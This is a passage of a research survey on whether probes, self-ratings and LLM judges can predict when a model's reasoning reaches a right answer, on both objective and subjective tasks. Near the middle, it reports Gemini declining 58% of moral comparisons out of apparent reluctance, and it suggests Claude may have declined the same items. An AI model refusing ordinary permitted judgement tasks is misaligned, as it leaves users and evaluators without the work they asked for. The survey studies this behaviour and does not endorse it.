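Most of what the probe detected was therefore a property of the question. Of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the one clear exception was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and tested on GSM8K, where its AUROC barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. The same model's AUROC fell to 0.51 on the other two benchmarks.

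The early hidden states may contain information about the path even when the within-question score is low. A probe trained on pooled questions can do well by detecting difficulty, so its training does little to make it learn subtler differences between paths. Bulut therefore also trained a probe to separate attempts at the same problem, but found only a small average effect, concentrated in three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

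He and colleagues also tested whether the model could already answer when a probe predicted success. They cut GSM8K reasoning paths from two of the models at various points, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions from each cut. Near the start, almost none of these forced answers were right, yet a probe on the same hidden states already predicted the eventual outcome well. This result alone is ambiguous, since a model can have a good plan before it has an answer. Together with the within-question scores, it suggests that the early signal mostly reflects how likely the model is to solve that question.

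Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty based on token probabilities, including entropy and self-certainty, on five reasoning models. Averaged over a whole response, every measure was also better at identifying which questions a model tends to get right than which of its answers to a given question are right. For gpt-oss-20b, all four had within-question AUROCs close to 0.5, which is chance level.

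Information about difficulty was available early in the response, while information about the particular answer was concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues therefore used certainty at the start to choose how many answers to sample, and certainty near the end to weight each answer's vote. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain vote among 256 answers, and used 82% fewer tokens.

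In the same study, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher average certainty than ordinary words in every model. This matters for tasks without an answer key. A trace about a poem, for example, contains few digits or symbols, so its average certainty may be low simply because it is mostly words.

### Comparing paths phase by phase

He and colleagues look for a signal specific to the reasoning path by training on differences between paths that answer the same question. They call this method PAIR (phase-aligned intra-question reasoning).

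The method first splits each path into steps, using markers such as "Step 2" or "Next", and averages the hidden states of the four tokens at the end of each step. Paths differ in their number of steps, and the second step of one solution may restate the problem while the second step of another does the main calculation. PAIR therefore assigns each step to a phase according to its relative position. If a path has *L* steps and there are *K* phases, step *j* goes to phase

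$$b=1+\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{L-1}\right).$$

With five phases, the steps of a three-step path go to phases 1, 3 and 5, and the steps of an eight-step path go to phases 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

Within each phase, PAIR then pairs every hidden state **h**⁺ from a successful path with every **h**⁻ from an unsuccessful path on the same question, up to a limit of 128 pairs. It trains a linear score *s*(**h**) = **w**·**h** + *b*₀ to be higher for the successful path by minimising

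$$-\sum\log\sigma\bigl(s(\mathbf{h}^{+})-s(\mathbf{h}^{-})\bigr)$$

plus a penalty on large weights. The difference inside the brackets equals **w**·(**h**⁺ − **h**⁻). Any part of the hidden state that depends only on the question is the same in both paths and cancels out, so the score cannot improve by learning which questions are easy.

On new questions, PAIR's within-question AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 across the four models and three benchmarks. It is tempting to set these figures beside the 0.51 to 0.55 that the ordinary probe averaged, but the ordinary probe read the path 15% of the way along, while these PAIR scores come from the last phase, close to the answer. He and colleagues also tested ordinary probes at later points. Averaging all twelve combinations gives a fairer comparison:

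| Probe | Part of the path it reads | Average within-question AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% of the way along | 0.53 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Ordinary | 25% of the way along | 0.57 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Ordinary | Just before the answer | 0.72 | 0.48–0.92 |
| PAIR | Last phase | 0.80 | 0.61–0.94 |

Moving an ordinary probe to the end of the path accounts for much of the improvement. The remaining gap may be partly due to training data, since PAIR was trained on up to 32 paths per question, while the ordinary probes placed 25% of the way through the path and just before the answer were trained on only one path per question.

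Even a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question can reflect something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Its probe ranked the right answer above a wrong one to the same question in 71% of 237 pairs, using only text in which neither had yet stated an answer. But in 78% of the pairs, the right answer came later than the wrong one. The probe scored 76% on those pairs and 52%, close to chance, on the rest. A simple method based only on which words occurred in the last 48 tokens did at least as well. The probe may mostly have detected that a wrong path was about to finish.

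He and colleagues also tried to improve the model's answers, as well as predict whether they were right. They steered Llama-3.1-8B as it wrote by adding PAIR's direction for the current phase to the hidden state whenever the state scored below the usual range for successful paths. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH-500 and from 74.6% to 76.0% on BBH. The MATH-500 test used only about 150 problems, and steering corrected eleven answers and spoiled three, for a net gain of eight.

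Steering worked best in the early phases and did almost nothing in the last ones on GSM8K and MATH-500, although the scores predict correctness best in the last phase. By then there may be little reasoning left to change. The experiment supports the idea that PAIR's directions affect how the model reasons, but only in one model. It also compared steering only with no steering, so steering in an unrelated direction might have helped too.

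PAIR needs paths labelled as successful or unsuccessful, so somebody would first have to choose a target for the refugee comment, such as the majority label. Paths ending in "hateful" would then count as successful and paths ending in "not hateful" as unsuccessful. If most comments in the training set had the same majority label, PAIR could score well by detecting which verdict a path would reach, without measuring how well the path was argued.

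### When correctness and self-judgement conflict

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the model may still endorse its right answers more often than its wrong ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates correctness from endorsement by looking for cases where they conflict.

Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematical problems and questions about actors in films, eight times each. For every question with both right and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each at random. The model then had to say whether it believed the answer was correct, and Lu kept only pairs in which both judgements were fairly confident. Asked for 14 × 14, for example, a model might answer 197 and then give a probability of 0.86 to "Yes" when asked whether that is correct. There are four possible combinations:

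| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A signal for correctness should rank B above C, and a signal for self-judgement should rank C above B.

Lu first built a correctness direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, before the model had to judge it, and the calculation did not use the model's judgements. Lu then applied the direction from mathematics to the film questions, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model had endorsed above right answers that it had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that ordering.

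The next step was to separate the two influences. If *μ* is the average hidden state of each group, the directions are

$$W_{\text{correct}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\bigr],\qquad W_{\text{self}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\bigr].$$

The differences in the first formula compare right and wrong answers that the model judged the same way, and those in the second compare endorsed and rejected answers that are both right or both wrong. When Lu applied the directions to the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement on the conflict cases with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, which are all worse than guessing. The pattern held when Lu estimated both directions from differences between answers to the same question, so training within questions, as PAIR does, might not remove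 the problem.

It is odd that a correctness direction does worse than chance. This may happen because a yes-or-no judgement doesn't record how firmly the model endorses an answer. If the model endorses right answers a little more firmly than wrong ones, the difference between groups A and C still contains some self-judgement.

Lu's test is deliberately hard. The model's own judgement is wrong in every conflict case, so any signal based on the same evidence will do poorly on these cases. Lu does not estimate how common they are in ordinary use, and a probe that tracks the model's self-judgement can still predict correctness well wherever that judgement is usually right. None of the four models tested was a dedicated reasoning model.

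All the tests used questions with answer keys. The result implies that, on questions without them, a probe trained on mathematics might give the verdict "hateful" a high score simply because it matches the model's own belief, regardless of how the panel split.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Even a signal that tracked the quality of the written reasoning would not predict correctness perfectly, because a model can reach a right answer through an invalid trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in very small models trained from scratch on artificial word problems. In one problem, the model is given the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, and must work out the number of organs in the marsh. A program checks every step and accepts the trace as valid if the model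 defines each quantity before using it, uses the inputs that the problem requires at every step, does the arithmetic correctly, and ends with the requested quantity.

The models trained on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On longer problems, more of their right answers came with invalid traces:

| Operations needed | Accuracy | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
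| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

A perfect detector of valid traces would give 31.6% of the right answers to 23-operation problems the same low score as the wrong answers, which limits its AUROC to 0.84. A human reader would miss many of the invalid traces. About half of those that led to right answers at this length had correct form and arithmetic, and their only error was using the wrong quantities. Some of these errors are harmless, because the program rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value.

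Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. Models trained on traces from other problems never wrote a valid trace, but they still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. A model trained without traces answered 88% correctly, so these problems could be solved without them. In a more informative experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in roughly the first tenth of each trace's sentences. On problems with 23 operations, the resulting model was right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on clean traces and 18% for the one trained without traces. Its traces helped it find the answer, even though none passed the check.

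The researchers warn against extending these figures to the largest models. Still, the results are a reason for caution when there is no answer key and only the argument can be assessed. A reader who finds a moral argument convincing may be judging only its form. In these experiments, the link between a valid trace and a right answer was weakest on problems unlike those in training, and the hardest moral or aesthetic questions a model faces may also be unlike its training problems.

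### Answers that the model settles on early

Zhai and colleagues cut traces short and found that the last part is often unnecessary. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, after which the forced answer matched the one it eventually gave. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. The researchers left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the jump would probably come even earlier in a sample of all questions.

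They then altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when the altered numbers came after the jump, and 61% of the time when they came before it. The second test also removed the rest of the trace, which might otherwise have helped the model recover, so the two rates are not fully comparable. Sentences after the jump often contained hedges and renewed checks, but these rarely changed the answer.

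How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b would eventually choose. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the choice from the start of the trace, well before another model could identify an answer by reading it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the reading model improved together as DeepSeek-R1's trace went on. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

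Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, though they could not establish that these happened at the same moments as the shifts. Their result compares whole responses, so it is compatible with Scalena and colleagues' sentence-level finding that late hedges have little effect. A model may hedge more on questions where it is really uncertain and carry on hedging after it has settled on an answer.

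*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal commitment to an answer with their written reasoning, using nine models and seven benchmarks. On average, the two matched on 61.9% of steps, where either both had reached the answer or neither had. The paper measures commitment by the probability that a model's layers give to the correct answer, so it cannot detect commitment to a wrong one. This limits the measure's use for telling right reasoning paths from wrong ones.

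Text that the model writes after settling on an answer can distort an average over the whole trace, much as padding does. Scalena and colleagues' method could find the point where the model settled, even on a subjective task, because it compares each forced answer with the model's final answer and requires no answer key. For instance, it could show that a model settled on "hateful" in its second sentence.

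### Steps that only look important

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well language models can identify the steps in a trace that affect the final answer. They restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step and measured the share of new continuations that reached the original final answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is added. In one solution to a geometry problem, a sentence suggesting a possible error in the setup made no difference. A similar later sentence, suggesting an error in the coordinates of one point, raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

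Important steps were rare. In the smallest model, with its reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the share by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other models to find these steps from the text. On the scale they used, random guessing scores about 0.02, and noise in the measurements limits the best achievable score to about 0.6. Models trained for this task scored about 0.3 on traces with wrong answers but at most 0.1 on traces with right ones. Some of the success on wrong answers may have come from an easy clue, since the important step was often the one that stated the answer.

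The restarts also show how much a model's success depends on the question. With reasoning mode off, the smallest model was already likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 24% of responses. With it on, this rose to 61%, which accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers dropped the longest reasoning traces, which probably came from harder questions.

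Du and colleagues also ran the restarts on moral judgements, using 100 stories from the Scruples dataset. They chose stories in which a large majority of readers thought the narrator was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, they added a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. The hint raised the share of the model's verdicts that favoured the narrator from 37% to 95%. It also cut the share of responses with at least one important step from 58% to 15%.

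With the hint, most traces still read like deliberation, but the verdict hardly depended on them. Sampling more reasoning paths would probably have produced strong agreement on a verdict that most readers rejected. The experiment used one small model, an artificial hint and stories on which readers largely agreed, so it doesn't show what happens when readers are divided.

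## Studies that compare objective and subjective tasks

To find out whether a signal predicts correctness less well on subjective tasks, researchers have to compute it on both subjective and objective tasks. The broadest such comparison, by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, used models' ratings of themselves rather than features of the reasoning trace. It found that these ratings predicted failure slightly less well on subjective tasks. Studies of models that judge other models' answers also compare the two kinds of task. Two studies examine traces on questions about social groups, but those questions have answer keys.

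### Self-ratings on 38 tasks

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested twelve models, from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The tasks covered eight domains, such as coding, mathematics and understanding people. Besides effort, ability, pleasantness and confidence, the models rated how well they had understood the task and how it affected their goals and self-esteem. Each model gave its ratings in the same reply as its answer, with confidence last so that it could not influence the other ratings. The researchers did not define the terms and took no position on whether the ratings reflect anything inside the model. They reversed the effort scale, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

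The three language models that separated objective from subjective tasks also sorted the tasks in other ways, for example by whether they call for deliberate reasoning or a quick, intuitive answer. With the answers of all twelve models pooled, the AUROCs were:

| Type of task | Confidence | Effort | Best single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.685 | 0.736 | Effort |
| Subjective | 0.610 | 0.630 | Effort |
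| Deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | Effort |
| Quick and intuitive | 0.697 | 0.665 | Ability (0.718) |
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | Ability (0.856) |

Effort was the best predictor of correctness on tasks that require reasoning, while ability and confidence were better predictors on factual recall. This makes sense because a model that doesn't know a date can give a wrong one without any extra effort.

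Self-reported effort correlated only weakly with response length, at 0.14 on the standard tasks and 0.10 on the hard ones. Effort ratings seem to depend much more on how difficult the question looks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used McFadden's pseudo-R², a measure of fit, to test how much each rating improved a regression that predicted correctness. On the standard tasks, adding effort to a regression that already included prompt and response lengths raised pseudo-R² by 0.088. The gain was less than 0.008 when the regression instead included difficulty ratings from Claude Opus 4.7, which saw only the questions. An outside model could therefore provide most of the same information without seeing the answer, much as probes can predict success before a model starts writing.

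To compare task types more carefully, the researchers computed an AUROC for each model on each task, using whichever of the seven ratings did best. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that combines effects common to all the models with an adjustment for each one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1 S_i+\gamma\,a_{ij}+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here *S*ᵢ is 1 if task *i* is subjective and 0 if it is objective, *a*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy of model *j* on that task, *u*ⱼ is the adjustment for the model, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the variation left over. The estimate of *β*₁ was −0.027 (standard error 0.012, *p* = 0.024). For a typical model that gets 60% of a task right, the equation predicts an AUROC of 0.667 on an objective task and 0.640 on a subjective one.

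This difference is small. In similar regressions, factual tasks scored 0.085 higher than conceptual tasks, and pure retrieval tasks scored 0.134 higher than commonsense reasoning tasks.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not account for the gap. The regression partly supports this, since the gap remains after adjusting for accuracy. But the effect of accuracy had a p-value of 0.064, which is weak evidence that difficulty doesn't matter. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how much the questions within a task differ in difficulty. The researchers found that effort, ability and confidence predicted failure better in domains where accuracy varied more between tasks, with correlations of about 0.5. If the same holds within tasks, a subjective task whose questions are about equally hard would have a lower AUROC for that reason alone.

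### Why the pooled gap is larger

In the pooled data, the AUROC for effort was 0.106 higher on objective tasks than on subjective ones, about four times the gap in the regression. As with pooled questions, a rating can score well on pooled tasks just by reflecting which task an answer came from. Average accuracy on the standard objective tasks ranged from 4%, for guessing the pronunciation of Japanese characters drawn in text symbols, to 93%, for naming chemical elements. On the six standard subjective tasks with a reported accuracy, it ranged only from 71% to 94%, so there was less variation between tasks for a rating to pick up.

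The direction of a difference can even reverse between pooled and within-task results. Deliberate reasoning tasks had a slightly higher pooled AUROC than intuitive ones when each type used its best rating, but their AUROC was 0.040 lower in the regression, which works task by task.

The same problem affects the finding that combining ratings helps more on objective tasks. Combining all seven ratings raised the average AUROC across the twelve models from 0.747 to 0.790 on objective tasks and from 0.638 to 0.658 on subjective ones. Some of the larger gain may come from recognising more reliably which task an answer comes from, which would not help someone decide which of a model's verdicts on offensive comments to trust.

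### How firm is the within-task gap?

The regression adjusts for differences between models but not for differences between tasks. If failures on one task are unusually hard to predict, all twelve models may have low AUROCs on it, and the regression treats these as twelve separate pieces of evidence. A standard correction for results that come in groups of *m* multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

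where *ρ* is the share of the leftover variation that the members of a group have in common. With twelve models per task and a *ρ* of 0.1, the standard error would grow from 0.012 to about 0.017, and the p-value would rise to about 0.12. Even a *ρ* just above 0.03 would push it past the usual threshold of 0.05. The tasks are not fully independent either, since six of the 33 objective ones are versions of a single cause-and-effect test in three Indian languages.

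Using the best of seven ratings also inflates the AUROC by chance, especially on small tasks. Suppose a task has 32 questions, a model gets half of them right, and the seven ratings are unrelated to correctness and to one another. The best rating would still have an AUROC of about 0.64 on average. With 200 questions, it would be about 0.56. Real ratings overlap, so the effect in the study is probably smaller, but it favours the objective tasks. At least thirteen of those have 60 questions or fewer, compared with two of the nine subjective tasks whose size the researchers give.

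The two groups of tasks also differ in format. Ten of the twelve subjective tasks are multiple choice, while at least eleven of the objective ones require the model to produce its own answer. Lucky guesses are more common in multiple choice, and Althoubi's formula shows that they lower the highest AUROC any signal can reach.

The subjective tasks may also not be very subjective. The language models that classified them had an average kappa of only 0.57 across all five classification schemes. The tasks labelled subjective include choosing the phrase most closely related to "home town", working out that a user wants to add a song to a playlist, and answering questions about long company reports, and few of these depend on anyone's values.

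Bhattacharyya and colleagues still scored every task against a fixed key. In one task, the model writes a press headline for a physics paper, and the headline is scored by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference headline. A good headline in different words would count as a failure. They acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to creative writing or dialogue, where quality is a matter of degree or taste.

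### One right answer in 43

One of the few tasks about values is a set of 43 moral comparisons. In one item, the model must say whether a girl who tells a classmate that she seems to have gained weight acts more or less morally than a teenager who stares openly at a disfigured woman. GPT-5.2 mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.3 70B matched the human consensus used as the answer key on 44% to 58% of the items. Claude matched it on one of the 43 (2.3%).

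Claude's score almost certainly does not measure its moral judgement, because a model that flipped a coin for every item would do this badly only about once in 200 billion attempts. Claude may have declined to choose, or written its answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. The researchers do not explain the figure. They describe accuracy on the moral task as relatively high compared with science and mathematics, which is true of the other five models but not of Claude. If the score is an error, it can have had little effect on the overall gap, because the regression covers about 500 combinations of model and task.

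The other five scores are a bigger problem for studying moral questions. Guessing between two options gives 50%, and with only 43 items, all five scores are within about one standard error of that. If a model's choices are unrelated to the answer key, no rating, probe or feature of the trace can predict which choices will match it.

When given the option to abstain, Gemini declined 58% of the moral comparisons but fewer than 1% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, of which it could solve only 21%. Its accuracy on the moral items it answered was 56%, compared with 58% on the full set. Its abstentions therefore look more like reluctance to make moral judgements than an estimate of its chance of being right. DeepSeek declined about half of the moral comparisons, and its accuracy rose from 58% to 67%, but the higher figure is based on only 21 answers.

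### Models that score other models' answers

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges that score an answer or choose the better of two. Judging makes objective and subjective tasks easier to compare, because the same model can apply both kinds of standard to the same answers in the same format.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models and three people score 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. One score, task quality, covers requirements that a rater can verify. The others are linguistic acceptability and hallucination, meaning whether the answer makes things up. The researchers treat hallucination as subjective, which is debatable, since people can often check whether a claim is invented. The average correlations between pairs of raters were:

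| What the raters scored | Two people | Model and person | Two models | Model–person agreement as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucination | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

The models came closer to human agreement on task quality than on either of the other scores. Mukherjee and colleagues also express this geometrically. They treat each rater's scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer, so that a correlation *r* corresponds to an angle

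$$\theta=\arccos|r|.$$

An angle of 0° means two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and 90° means they are uncorrelated. The researchers compared the models' scores and one person's scores with the average of the other two people's scores. For task quality, the angle was 60.7° for the models and 56.4° for the person, a difference of 4.3°. The difference was 11.0° for linguistic acceptability and 9.3° for hallucination.

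Using the same reference for people and models matters because the average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's scores. If the researchers had compared the models with the average of all three people, the models' correlation on task quality would have been 0.519, and the models would have appeared to agree with people better than people agree with one another.

The percentages in the table are also not shares of the best possible result. If each person's scores were a common judgement plus independent noise, a perfect judge's correlation with one person would be the square root of the correlation between two people. Dividing by that square root gives 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucination, so the contrast remains. The correction makes less sense if people disagree because their standards differ, because then there is no single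 judgement for a perfect judge to match.

On linguistic acceptability and hallucination, two models agreed with each other about as well as two people did, but they agreed much less with people. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the human one, and a vote among them would reinforce it. The gap was wider in a second dataset of medical advice, where judges chose the better of two answers and kappa was 0.445 between models but 0.128 between models and people. Training three models on human ratings made them use more of the scale but barely changed the angle between their scores and people's.

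These results concern scores and agreement among different models. They don't cover reasoning traces or agreement among repeated runs of one model. They show that judges match people less often on subjective standards, but not whether any signal can predict when they will match. The study had only one objective standard, so something else about task quality could also explain the contrast.

### Probes on a judge's hidden states

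In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a language model judge reads two responses to a prompt, writes a reasoning trace and chooses one response. A probe then uses the judge's hidden state at the last token to estimate the probability that the choice is right. This hidden state comes after the trace and can reflect it, so the probe's estimate is more closely tied to the reasoning than a self-rating is, although the probe does not measure any feature of the written text.

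In the correctness data, which come from tests of mathematics, science, code and following instructions, one response is right and the other wrong. In the preference data, the right choice is the response that a person preferred on LM Arena, a website where users compare models. Averaged over eight judges, the expected calibration errors were:

| Signal | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.055 | 0.078 |
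| Stated confidence | 0.140 | 0.162 |
| Share of ten sampled verdicts | 0.174 | 0.191 |

On average, all three signals were somewhat less well calibrated on preferences than on correctness, but the judges differed widely. Stated confidence was better calibrated on preferences for four of the eight. For Qwen 32B, the calibration error of the vote share fell from 0.137 on correctness to 0.065 on preferences. The probe's results were more consistent across judges. Its calibration error was higher on preferences for six judges, or seven when measured by the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins and which Radharapu and colleagues consider more stable.

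A probe can have a low calibration error and still have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Radharapu and colleagues report no AUROC in their main comparison, so the comparison doesn't show whether probes are worse at ranking choices about preferences.

The probes also had trouble on new data. They were better calibrated than stated confidence for most judges on JudgeBench, whose pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect response, but worse for most on RewardBench, which focuses heavily on chat and human preference. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the difference to RewardBench being easier, since cautious probabilities are less accurate when the judge is nearly always right. But the benchmarks differ in both difficulty and subject matter, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

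Overconfidence also occurs outside preference tasks. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges on one benchmark, JudgeBench. GPT-4o chose the correct response about half the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.39.

### Moving a calibration map to a new task

A developer who finds that a judge is overconfident can correct its scores with a calibration map, a formula that turns each score into a more realistic probability. A common choice, Platt scaling, replaces a score *s* with

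$$g(s)=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{s}{1-s}+b\right),$$

where *σ* is the function that the probes use to produce probabilities, and *a* and *b* come from answers that someone has already marked. It would be convenient to fit the map on mathematics, where marking is cheap, and then use it on moral questions.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well recalibration maps fitted in one domain work in another. They used stated probabilities of correctness from thirteen judges and tested 1,176 transfers between eight domains, including arithmetic, code, reading comprehension and summarisation. Recalibration with Platt scaling did harm in 34% of transfers. Fitting a simpler map on 16 marked answers from the new domain reduced that share to 9%.

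Differences in accuracy (the share of judged answers that are correct) between the old and new domains were only weakly related to such failures. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Accuracy can stay the same while calibration gets worse. For example, suppose that half the answers in a domain score 0.4 and half score 0.6. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated and overall accuracy is 50%. If none of the first group and all of the second are right, accuracy is still 50%, but each score is off by 0.4. The ranking in that second case is perfect, so checking AUROC would not reveal the problem either. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain from unmarked answers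 alone.

Each transfer used only 24 test answers, so single results are noisy. More importantly, none of the eight domains is subjective, so the study cannot show whether a map fitted on mathematics would fail on moral questions. Such a failure would not show that moral questions are special, because maps often fail between two objective domains. The remedy is also harder to apply to subjective tasks, because a developer would have to decide whose judgement the marks should represent before marking 16 answers.

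### Traces that end in stereotyped answers

Research on social bias does examine the written trace. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses BBQ, a multiple-choice test about stereotypes. For example, a passage might mention a poor person and a rich one, followed by a question about which of them uses drugs. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the right choice is "unknown". Although the subject is sensitive, a reader can check the answer against the passage, so the task is closer to objective than subjective.

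Ramineni and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 label six behaviours in each trace, such as making assumptions about a group, drawing on outside knowledge and overthinking. They define overthinking as repeated second-guessing, or returning to the same options more than three times. Overthinking makes a trace longer, so the label overlaps with trace length. The researchers looked for behaviours that predicted a biased answer, meaning a wrong answer that matched the stereotype, in about 125,000 traces from two Qwen3 models.

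Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer, especially when the passage left the answer open. For those passages, the researchers report an odds ratio of 2.34, where a value above 1 means that the behaviour goes with higher odds of a biased answer. Similarly, in mathematics, long traces with many reversals often end in errors.

The full regression had an AUROC of 0.98 on new traces, but its inputs also included the model, the prompt, the social group and whether the passage contained the answer. The last input is a strong clue, because biased answers occur mostly when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The regression also predicts only biased answers, not other mistakes. The models answered 9.6% of the questions wrongly, but only 0.7% of all answers were biased. Most of the other errors were replies of "unknown" when the passage did give the answer, which the regression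 counts as unbiased. A signal that predicts stereotyping well might therefore predict correctness poorly.

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) examined whether the quality of a model's reasoning is related to whether its answer is right. They prompted five open models to reason step by step on four tests of gender bias, in which "unknown" was always the right answer. Three of the researchers labelled 257 traces by hand, and classifiers trained on those labels labelled another 27,308. Logically coherent reasoning was about equally common whether the model answered "unknown" or gave a biased answer.

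The result suggests that a well-argued trace is little reason to trust the answer on this kind of question, although the classifiers' mistakes would tend to hide a small difference, and only one of the five models, QwQ, had been through reasoning training. Saying that the passage contained too little information did go with right answers. But "unknown" was always correct, so a model that said this had more or less given its answer already, and the remark was hardly a separate signal. On a test where some passages did contain the answer, the same remark would often come before a mistake, as it probably did in many of the Qwen3 models' wrong replies of "unknown".

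## Whether reasoning models register human disagreement

In every test so far, answers were scored as right or wrong. But when three of five annotators call the refugee comment hateful, knowing that people disagree may help a moderator more than knowing that "hateful" might be wrong. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can identify the items people disagree on. Most of this evidence comes from asking models about annotators or about their own confidence, but a content-moderation experiment also measured the length of the reasoning trace.

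### Two ways to measure a match with human disagreement

Suppose a share *p* of annotators answers yes to a yes-or-no question. The variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when they split evenly and 0 when they all agree. If a model predicts that the share will be *p̂*, its predicted variance is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*). Variance correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two variances across a set of items *d*:

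$$\mathrm{VarCorr}=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(p_d(1-p_d),\ \hat p_d(1-\hat p_d)\bigr).$$

It is high when the model predicts more disagreement on the items that people disagree about more. The second measure, distributional alignment, is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares over *N* items:

$$\mathrm{DistAlign}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\lvert p_d-\hat p_d\rvert.$$

Despite its name, it is a distance, so lower is better.

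The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of people find the refugee comment hateful and 80% find a second comment hateful:

| | Refugee comment | Second comment | Variance correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.80 | | |
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.70 | −1 | 0.125 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.10 | +1 | 0.500 |

Model A predicts both shares fairly well but wrongly predicts more disagreement about the second comment than the first. Model B gets the majority verdict wrong on both comments but correctly predicts more disagreement about the first. (With two items, the correlation can only be +1 or −1.) Cautious predictions also do well on distance. A program that always predicted 50% would have a distance of 0.2 here, much better than Model B's, even though it wouldn't distinguish the two comments.

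### Verifiable-reward and preference training

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used these measures to compare two kinds of training. Verifiable-reward training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check, as in mathematics or code. Preference training rewards answers that people are predicted to prefer. The researchers tested preference-trained models with and without written reasoning, and verifiable-reward models with their usual long traces. The models came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and were tested with and without five worked examples in the prompt.

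They also obtained the predicted share in two ways. They either asked the model what percentage of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted its answers. This makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 settings, though they left the largest models out of the repeated sampling because of the cost.

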